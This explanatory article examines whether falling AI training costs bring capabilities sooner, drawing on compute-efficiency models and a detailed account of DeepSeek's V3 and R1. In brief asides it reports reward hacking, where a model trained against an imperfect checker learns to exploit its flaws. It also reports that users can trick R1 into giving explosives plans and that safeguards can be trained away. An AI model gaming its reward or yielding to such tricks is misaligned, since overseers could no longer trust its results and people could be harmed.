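# Whether cheaper, more capable AI brings utopia or catastrophe sooner

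## How falling costs can bring AI's effects forward

The cost of building an artificial intelligence (AI) model with a given ability falls quickly. Abilities that only the richest companies could afford at first become affordable for smaller firms, then university groups, and eventually individuals. Researchers disagree about whether this brings AI's benefits and dangers sooner or only changes who owns capable models, leaving the timing roughly the same. The disagreement drew wide public attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came near the best American ones at a much lower price.

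Much of the argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A timeline is a person's or forecasting model's estimate of when such AI will arrive. The frontier means both the most capable models at a given date and the companies that make them.

### Training, inference and the scaling curve

Leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, known as weights or parameters. During training, a computer processes a very large amount of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do other work. Both use compute, the computing work that specialised chips perform, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A developer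 pays for training once per model and for inference every time somebody uses it. Acquiring the compute, data and skilled labour to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

Developers pay these sums because models improve fairly predictably with more compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this scaling curve with round numbers. In his example, each tenfold increase in training cost raises the share of important coding tasks a model can solve by 20 percentage points: a $1 million model might solve 20%, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%.

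Better chips shift this curve by performing more operations per dollar, and better algorithms and data shift it by reducing the number of operations a given result requires. If efficiency doubles, Amodei's 40% model costs $5 million, and the $10 million budget buys a better one. The combined effect can be large even over a few years. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

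### The access effect and the performance effect

That example comes from Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, who turned the two kinds of progress into a small formal model. A developer invests i dollars in training. A function f_h, the price performance of hardware, converts the money into a compute budget b, so that b = f_h(i). A second function, f_a, the efficiency of algorithms, converts the compute budget into performance p. Putting one inside the other gives

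p = f_a(f_h(i)).

The combined function is called compute efficiency, which is how much model performance a given sum spent on training compute buys. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as write a working program. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear fairly abruptly once performance passes some threshold.

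Both functions improve over time, so the same investment buys a better model next year than this year. This is the performance effect, and it applies to the richest developer as well as everyone else. Suppose that i dollars bought performance p last year. This year i dollars buy more than p, and because performance rises continuously with spending, some smaller sum now buys exactly p. More actors can therefore afford that level of performance, which is the access effect. On a graph with investment on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical axis, an efficiency gain moves the whole curve. The upward shift is the performance effect, and the leftward shift is the access effect.

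Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe derived this pair of effects for data before it was applied to compute. Their 2020 paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, considers what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from fewer examples. They found it only partly true that such progress would erode the position of data-rich companies, because those companies also gain from it and may have more to gain.

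Pilz and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three kinds of actor: a large compute investor, a secondary actor such as a smaller company, and a compute-limited actor such as an academic group. Their diagram has no numbers, so the ones here are invented. The large investor spends $1 billion on each training run, the company $20 million and the academic group $20,000, while the cost of any given performance falls to a quarter each year. At the start, a dangerous ability X, such as finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, would cost $4 billion to train, and a more dangerous ability Y would cost $256 billion.

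| Year | Cost of X | Cost of Y | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 billion | $256 billion | Nobody can train either |
| 1 | $1 billion | $64 billion | The large investor reaches X |
| 4 | $16 million | $1 billion | The company reaches X; the large investor reaches Y |
| 7 | $244,000 | $16 million | The company reaches Y |
| 9 | $15,000 | $977,000 | The academic group reaches X |
| 12 | $240 | $15,000 | The academic group reaches Y |

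The large investor reaches each level of ability first. The company follows after three years and the academic group after eight. This delay between a frontier model reaching a level of ability and a follower matching it is called the lag. In their summary of the model in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe how the large investor has already reached a higher level by the time the company catches up to the previous one.

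If costs fell sixteenfold a year instead of fourfold, every interval in the table would halve. The large investor would have X in six months, and the company would catch up in about a year and a half. If costs stood still, a fixed budget of $1 billion would never reach X. So in the model, falling costs make an ability both appear and spread sooner.

In practice, budgets grow. Training GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI, cost about $4.6 million in 2020, and training its successor, GPT-4, reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. If the large investor in the example also quadruples its spending every year, it reaches Y in year 2 instead of year 4, while the company still reaches it in year 7. Growing investment brings forward the date when Y is first reached but not the date when followers reach it, so the lag widens from three years to five.

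The model covers only training, which is a real limitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinements after initial training and from extra compute during use, which lets an AI model work through intermediate steps before answering. An actor who can afford to train an AI model with X may be unable to afford running it at length or in many copies.

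### Where the simple model needs correcting

Some tasks have a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further efficiency gives the leader next to nothing there, while it still helps everyone below. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns alone can produce much the same result. They compare a leader whose spending grows by a factor g_i each year with a "meek" developer whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better hardware (g_h) and better algorithms (g_a). What counts is effective compute: training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. Starting from the same amount C₀, the difference in their prediction error after t years is

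A[(g_h g_a)^t C₀]^(−α) − A[(g_h g_a g_i)^t C₀]^(−α),

where A and α are constants taken from measured scaling laws. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap widens at first and then closes. With the values in the paper the leader's advantage peaks a little over three years after the start; with an older estimate of the scaling law it takes about ten. The evidence from actual models is mixed. Cheap commercial models did converge on the best ones in test scores, but among open models of a fixed size the gap looked constant or growing. The argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text, and the authors are unsure whether it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves.

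Whether the leader's advantage closes also depends on the metric. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the fixed-budget developer eventually catches up on any score with an upper limit. On a score without one, the gap persists unless the score grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute). They give the example of two software engineers, one of whom checks the AI's code every few hours and wants each stretch to be correct. Success cannot exceed 100%, so the cheap and expensive models will look more and more alike to this engineer. The other engineer wants to hand over ever longer tasks and will keep noticing the difference. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, which is enough for most people, even though the strongest engines keep improving.

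This distinction matters a good deal for dangerous abilities. If the harm requires only a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, followers will reach that level too, and the leader's extra performance is irrelevant. If the harm depends on outpacing a defender who is also improving, the leader's advantage may last.

A small lead in performance can be valuable even near a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a marginal speed advantage is enough to profit. They also describe winner-takes-all effects, in which an early leader can build its model into products that customers find hard to leave, or use early profits to reach a scale that smaller rivals cannot match. Tucker and colleagues observe that in a pure winner-takes-all market, an efficiency gain available to every firm does not change their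 ranking. A lead also matters for timing, because the profits from one model can pay for training the next.

The assumption that everyone has equal access to new methods is probably the weakest in the model. In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2; in 2023 it published almost none of this for GPT-4. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much such secrets matter, using test scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across the field had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute over the period. Differences between companies were larger, up to a factor of 61 among smaller models. At the frontier, however, 80–90% of performance was due to compute, which had grown nearly 5,000-fold for the top models.

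Catch-up progress is how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability falls. Frontier progress is how fast better algorithms and data improve the best models for a given amount of compute. Mertens and colleagues found a great deal of catch-up progress, with the compute needed for a modest test score falling fiftyfold among major developers, but only modest frontier progress. Taken alone, this suggests that better methods mostly spread existing abilities, while spending creates new ones. But the study measures compute in operations rather than dollars, so when chips get cheaper, the effect appears as growth in compute. The study also leaves out reasoning models and relies on outside estimates of the compute used for several large proprietary models.

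Even a published method may help some developers more than others. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older type of network it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a better one. When the saving grows with scale in this way, developers with large budgets gain most. The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards, so the paper's conclusions about frontier scale are extrapolations.

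Followers can also avoid the cost of training by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, run and modify. Meta released Llama 2 this way in July 2023. If the large investor in the example published its weights in year 1, the company and the academic group would have X that year instead of in years 4 and 9, provided they could pay for inference. Nobody can recall weights after release, and users can remove the safeguards more easily than from a model that stays on its developer's servers. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets followers avoid part of the training cost. Developers also sell access to models over the internet, which spreads their use but lets developers monitor it or cut it off.

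### Three meanings of "sooner"

Whether cheaper AI brings things "sooner" can depend on which of three events is meant: the best model in the world first reaching an ability, many actors having that ability, or society feeling its effects, good or bad.

The performance effect and growth in spending influence the first date, while the access effect, released weights, distillation and theft influence the second. The third date is harder to tie to either effect. The effects of an ability may come long after it has spread, or before, if one company sells it to hundreds of millions of customers. Performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice. Tucker and colleagues note that a self-driving car has little value as a mass product until its performance passes a threshold, even if it improves steadily before then.

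Benefits and harms may also arrive at different times. A tool that finds software flaws helps attackers break in and helps defenders repair the flaws first, and which effect is larger depends partly on who adopts the tool faster. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between the discovery of a dangerous ability at the frontier and its spread to malicious or careless actors. In the example, this period lasts at most three years if the company is the careless actor. Governments can use the period to prepare defences, with help from the large investor's better models. A faster fall in costs shortens the period, though it also improves the models available for defence. In biotechnology, however, even a very good model may not easily find a cure for an agent that a weaker model helped to design.

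### What moves a forecast

Falling costs can bring AI forward compared with a world in which costs stay the same, but they are a reason to shorten a forecaster's timeline only if they fall faster than the forecaster expected. Most serious forecasters already expect costs to fall. If they have assumed a fourfold decline each year and then observe one, they should not change their estimate, although the decline is one reason the estimate is as early as it is.

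Cheaper AI should change a forecaster's timeline only if costs fall faster or slower than expected. If the expected trend is a fourfold fall each year, a model that is twice as cheap as expected puts the field half a year ahead of schedule. If the forecaster treats this as a one-off, the timeline should shorten by about half a year at most. If it suggests that the trend itself is steeper than they had thought, the change could be much larger. Costs that fall more slowly than expected should lengthen the timeline. The effect also depends on which cost was surprising. An unexpectedly cheap copy of last year's model is evidence about catch-up progress, and about the frontier only if the same methods would improve the best models.

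In a January 2025 essay, Amodei applied this rule to DeepSeek. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" most likely in 2026–2027, and argued that DeepSeek's models did not change this forecast because they were roughly on a cost curve that such estimates had always included. Someone who did not know about the curve could reasonably have been shaken by the same news.

### The two theses

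One argument that cheaper AI will bring its effects forward is that leading companies will use efficiency gains to build stronger models. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with hundreds of thousands of advanced chips each, can use a competitor's discovery to train stronger models than they could before. Amodei argues that they will, because more intelligent models are so valuable that companies put the whole saving into better models and progress faster. More actors with capable models also means more experiments and more uses, including harmful ones. If AI becomes good enough at AI research, each improvement could also speed up the next. The extreme version is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. People who find this persuasive tend to think that time is short. The essay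 *The Game Board has been Flipped* reported general agreement that timelines were likely far shorter than most people had expected and urged those working on AI safety to rethink their plans, though that agreement may have had little to do with cost.

The opposing view is that competitors' reproduction of existing models leaves AI's long-run path unchanged. Marcus (2025) made part of this case in *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek*, arguing that R1 was cheaper to train than earlier models but no smarter, and so did not directly bring artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) any closer. A competitor that matches last year's model shows that the same ability now costs less, but someone still has to pay for or invent the next one. Marcus did expect copying to hurt the leading companies, because price wars would undercut their hopes of profit. If he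 is right, cheap imitation could even slow progress at the frontier by making investors less willing to fund it.

The two sides disagree about how a competitor's copy affects the leader's own f_a and i in the formula. A copy built with methods the leader already has changes neither, so in that case the second thesis is right about the frontier, even while the ability spreads. A copy that reveals a better method raises f_a for any leader who adopts it. It could raise or lower i, because a rival close behind may frighten a company into spending more or persuade its investors that no lead is worth paying for.

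## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the language models V3 in late December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V3 was a general-purpose model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3's base version further training in reasoning, so that the model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. DeepSeek published the weights of both models along with long papers on its methods, so outsiders can judge fairly well where the savings came from.

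### How V3 saved compute

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense network, every token passes through all the weights, so doubling the number of weights doubles the arithmetic. A mixture of experts avoids this by splitting parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and sending each token through only a few of them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, for each token.

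When a token reaches one of these layers, a router scores each of 256 experts on how well it suits the token. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, as does one shared expert that processes every token. If u is the token's representation on arrival, the layer computes

output = u + S(u) + g₁E₁(u) + … + g₈E₈(u),

where S is the shared expert, E₁ to E₈ are the chosen experts, and the weightings g are their scores, rescaled to add up to one.

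A router can easily come to favour a few experts, leaving the others poorly trained and the chips that run them idle. Earlier designs penalised the model for uneven use, which made it somewhat worse at its task. DeepSeek instead relied mostly on a bias added to each expert's score. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not how much each contributes to the output.

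Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion weights, shows roughly how much this saved. The two companies trained on similar amounts of text, but Willison notes in *DeepSeek v3* that Meta used 11 times as many GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the type of chip used for training.) Llama also has about 11 times as many active weights, 405 billion compared with V3's 37 billion. So the mixture of experts can account for nearly all of the difference, and DeepSeek got about as much useful arithmetic from an hour of chip time as Meta did.

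That was difficult because DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, which exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 sold elsewhere. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens constantly travel between them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated that without special measures, this traffic alone could have taken longer than the entire 55-day training run. DeepSeek scheduled the transfers to overlap with calculation and steered tokens towards experts on nearby chips. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, as Ben Thompson explains in the newsletter Stratechery. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* attributes a gain of somewhat less than twofold to this change. Even so, Epoch AI calculates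 that the chips ran at only about 23% of their theoretical speed.

Another technique, the compressed key-value cache, mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run. To write its next token, a language model consults all the earlier ones. Each earlier token has a "key", which the model uses to judge how relevant the token is, and a "value", which holds the information to take from it. Models normally keep these in memory to avoid recalculating them, and in a long conversation they take up a great deal of space. V3 stores one short vector per token instead:

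c = W_down h.

Here h is the token's internal representation, and W_down is a matrix that shrinks it into c. Two other matrices expand c back into keys and values when the model uses them. A second small vector records the token's position. The model learns all these matrices during training, so the compression keeps what is useful for prediction.

DeepSeek had already introduced this method in V2, earlier in 2024. It saves memory but requires extra arithmetic, which becomes substantial once a text exceeds about 5,000 tokens. Efficient text generation also helped DeepSeek train R1, because the model had to write millions of practice answers.

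### How R1 learned to reason

Developers had usually taught models to reason by showing them worked solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that V3's base version could learn through reinforcement learning alone, meaning trial and error with a reward for success. DeepSeek first tried this on an experimental model called R1-Zero. Each training step went as follows:

1. The software picked 32 questions in mathematics, coding, science or logic, all with answers that a computer could check.
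2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question.
3. A checking program rewarded each answer for being correct and for following a required format.
4. The software compared each reward r with the rewards for the other answers to the same question, using A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. It then adjusted the weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, while limiting how far the model could change at once.

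Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 were wrong, every answer would have the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already sometimes succeeds, which is partly why Epoch AI thinks most of the difficulty was in building V3.

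The technique is called group relative policy optimization. A common alternative trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group makes the second network unnecessary, which saves memory and compute.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

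To make R1 more usable, DeepSeek collected a few thousand readable examples, largely by having people and V3 rewrite R1-Zero's correct solutions. It trained the V3 base model on these and repeated the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and added about 200,000 samples of writing and other tasks. It then retrained the base model on the whole set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

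| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports. R1's largest gains over V3 were in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer almost instantly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt takes a long time to evaluate. Tasks such as writing have no reliable checker, and a model trained for long against an imperfect one learns to exploit its flaws. R1 therefore showed that reasoning could be added cheaply in some fields, but it provided much less evidence about other uses of AI.

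### What the $6 million paid for

The V3 report estimated the training cost by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek later published a similar calculation for R1.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, later training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
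| R1, creating training samples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The first three rows add up to $5.576 million, which is where the "$6 million" that many commentators attached to R1 came from. The R1 stage cost another $294,000. That figure came out only in September 2025, in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues in *Nature*. Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million that January, but it had to guess how many answers the model wrote in each step.

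Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating V3's cost, but the number is plausible. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek described could have done the training in the time stated. Anyone can confirm the model's size from its published weights, but the amount of training text is harder to verify. Amodei accepted the $6 million figure but noted that nobody outside the company could be completely sure of it.

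The figure leaves out costs that are much larger in total. DeepSeek stated that it had excluded earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also omits salaries, abandoned attempts and the chips that serve users. In part of its later training, V3 learned from the outputs of an early R1-type model, and the $10,000 for that stage does not include the cost of making that model.

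The rental price does not show the investment in hardware either. Amodei cites reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. At that price, about $20,000 each, the 2,048 chips in the V3 run would have cost about $41 million. All 50,000 could have supplied V3's GPU-hours in under three days. The $6 million is therefore roughly what it would cost to repeat the final run with rented chips and a method already worked out. It helps show how easily others could follow, but it is a poor guide to what developing such a model takes.

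Other companies may also have borne some of the cost. DeepSeek acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Thompson thought the company had probably also trained on rivals' outputs deliberately. DeepSeek's researchers told the *Nature* referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not rule this out but thought other labs' replications had shown that R1's training method worked without such copying.

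The difference in what users paid was larger than these costs would explain. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the gap to OpenAI's profit margins.

### The reactions of January 2025

Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after R1's release, and commentators drew very different conclusions about the future of AI. Jim Fan, a researcher at Nvidia, argued that if AI becomes ten times cheaper to train, the same chips can produce AI that is ten times more capable, so advances will come sooner. This is a strong version of the performance effect. A tenfold saving is equivalent to having ten times as much compute, but that does not make a model ten times as capable. In Amodei's illustration of the scaling curve, ten times as much compute raises the share of coding tasks solved by 20 percentage points.

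Fan's conclusion could still hold. If costs normally fall fourfold a year, an unexpected tenfold saving would put a company about 20 months ahead of schedule. But the leading companies would have to gain the full tenfold saving, and they were probably already using some of the same methods. Thompson notes, for example, that GPT-4 was believed to be a mixture of experts.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, thought the danger had moved closer. In *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher*, he attributed R1's low cost to many small engineering innovations. If he is right, no single secret protects the leading companies, and competitors can catch up by several routes. DeepSeek's paper supports some of the concern about misuse. It acknowledges that users can trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable,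 and that further training can weaken a public model's safeguards. The case is weaker for dangers from AI more capable than humans. OpenAI had already demonstrated o3, a much stronger reasoning model, so R1 could bring those dangers closer only by helping or provoking the leading companies.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was concerned mainly with the spread of capable models. OpenAI had hidden o1's chains of thought, which made them difficult to copy. R1's were open to everyone, and DeepSeek had shown that about 800,000 samples could turn ordinary models into reasoning models. In *Import AI 397*, Clark concluded that proliferation was now guaranteed and that withholding such samples no longer offered any control. This seems right for reasoning at R1's level, since users had downloaded R1 from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025 and nobody could take those copies back.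 It doesn't settle whether later, more dangerous abilities would spread in the same way.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told readers not to panic, because following a proven path is much easier than finding one, the $6 million covered only the final training run, and American companies probably still had the lead. None of this implies that transformative AI is far away. A trend that predicts a model like V3 also predicts much better ones, and Amodei, who was not surprised by DeepSeek, kept to his forecast that AI would surpass almost all humans in 2026–2027.

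### Was V3 on trend?

Amodei used numbers to argue that V3 was unsurprising. He guessed that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so he expected an equally good model to cost a third or a quarter as much by now. He estimated that V3 was about twofold behind on the scaling curve, meaning that the American companies could have reached its level with half of what they spent. Multiplying four by two, he concluded that V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as the American models of a year before. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", far less than the billions that people had been comparing with DeepSeek's $6 million. He therefore judged V3 to be "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

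This conclusion is sensitive to all three numbers. The last column below gives the Sonnet training cost at which V3, at $5.576 million, would have been on trend after a full year. V3 was ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than this and behind if it cost less.

| Yearly fall in cost | V3's distance behind | Expected saving | Break-even cost of Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | twofold | 3.4-fold | $19 million |
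| fourfold | none | fourfold | $22 million |
| fourfold | twofold | eightfold | $45 million |
| fourfold | threefold | twelvefold | $67 million |

The 1.68-fold rate comes from a 2020 paper by Amodei's former team at OpenAI. The rate is probably too low, because it covers only algorithms and he believed progress had sped up since. With his preferred figures, V3 was on trend or behind it if Sonnet cost $45 million or less. His estimate of "a few $10M's" for Sonnet fits that reasonably well, but he declined to give the exact cost.

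Public test scores only partly support placing V3 twofold behind. Sonnet did better at fixing real software (50.8% to V3's 42.0%) and at graduate-level science (65.0% to 59.1%). V3 did far better on the AIME (39.2% to 16.0%), although some of its mathematical skill came from the early R1-type model. Reducing these mixed results to one number requires judgement, and Amodei called the scaling curve a crude average. Epoch AI independently estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies. At a fourfold yearly rate, six months corresponds to a factor of two, so the estimates agree.

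V3 looks much more surprising when compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. A fourfold yearly decline would predict about a 1.8-fold reduction in five months. V3 used an eleventh of the GPU-hours that Llama did, and Thompson judged it the better model. Amodei may well be right that Anthropic was already this efficient, but for everyone who depended on published models and methods, V3 was well ahead of the trend.

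Amodei also had a stake in the answer. His company, Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek, and its investors and customers would be reassured if V3 were unremarkable. In the same essay, he argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China, a policy that DeepSeek's success seemed to call into question. The public evidence is broadly consistent with his account, but readers have to take his word for Sonnet's cost and Anthropic's internal test results.

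### What the trend did not predict

A cost curve shows roughly when an ability should become cheaper, but not who will make it cheaper first. Amodei conceded that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate the expected savings, and he called this geopolitically significant. Many people had assumed that training a leading model required chips with faster connections than the H800's. Forecasters who had expected the chip shortage to keep Chinese companies years behind had good reason to shorten their estimate of the lag, even if V3's cost was no surprise.

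R1 also showed how quickly a new training method could spread. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later, DeepSeek had a comparable model, and it published the method it had used. By September 2025, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, thought R1 might have influenced almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models. Tunstall reported that researchers were trying to extend the method beyond mathematics and coding.

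It is less clear whether the leading companies learned anything. Amodei considered R1 much less interesting than V3 because it essentially reproduced o1. A commenter in an online discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether he was underplaying R1-Zero, which had learned to reason without worked examples. Thompson also thought R1-Zero was the more important model. If the big companies already knew that this worked, R1 only increased competitive pressure at the frontier. If they did not, DeepSeek gave them a better method to apply with far more compute. Amodei wrote that Anthropic and many others had already found that reinforcement learning greatly improves reasoning, but he did not say whether any of them had achieved this without worked examples.

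He expected catching up to be easy only temporarily. In his view, AI had reached a "crossover point" at which companies were still spending very little on reinforcement learning for reasoning, so raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. Any company with a strong base model could afford this. Once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, he argued, few others would be able to keep up. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported fits his description of early 2025 very well. His prediction that few would keep up assumes that each company has to pay for its own reinforcement learning. Clark's point about the 800,000 samples suggests that a follower can avoid this expense by training on the reasoning of a model that another company has already paid to improve.

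## Measuring how fast the cost of a given capability falls

Whether V3 was on trend depends on Amodei's guess that the cost of a given result falls about fourfold a year. Researchers who have tried to measure this rate have arrived at figures from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, and the difference matters a great deal. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor r every year, then it takes

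t = ln N / ln r

years to fall by a factor N. Suppose a new ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 30 times what DeepSeek used for V3, and a smaller developer can afford only 10²⁴. That developer has to wait for a hundredfold fall, which takes 4.2 years at threefold a year, 2 years at tenfold and 1.1 years at sixtyfold. At 1.6-fold it takes about ten years. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, quotes a range of 3 to 60, which leaves a regulator very unsure how long a limit on training compute would hold.

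Most of these rates measure the fall in operations needed for a given capability, so they exclude savings from cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a sceptical essay, cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips deliver about 30% more operations per dollar each year. At that rate, a threefold yearly fall in operations would mean a nearly fourfold yearly fall in cost.

### Four estimates

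Most later work starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Every model had a score for predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles or in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The researchers began with a scaling law,

L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the prediction error, N the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods act like a steady yearly increase in N and D. A 2020 model with a billion weights might, for example, do as well as a 2018 model with two billion. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so the growth rates of "effective" N and D add up to the growth rate of effective compute. The best fit had the compute needed for a given error halving every 8.4 months, or falling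 about threefold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a range of 2–6× a year from a 2024 study, but the threefold figure is now mainly of historical interest. The data behind it end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the initial stage when a model learns to predict text, so they exclude reinforcement learning like R1's. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval to 1.5–64×.

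Predicting Wikipedia is also some distance from what people use AI for. Benchmarks are closer, but models outgrow each one within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is now the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took overlapping sets of tests, the fit can place an early model and a late one on the same scale even if they had no test in common.

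The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

In this formula, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). To estimate k, the researchers needed models that differed only in size, and they had enough data for only three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year (exp(0.297/0.168)).

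That number depends heavily on how it is calculated. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives 4-fold a year, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Central estimates from other versions of the calculation in the same paper range from 2.7-fold to 20-fold.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, used a much simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took scores from the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher found the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through these points shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median rate of decline was 16-fold a year and a weighted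 average was 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

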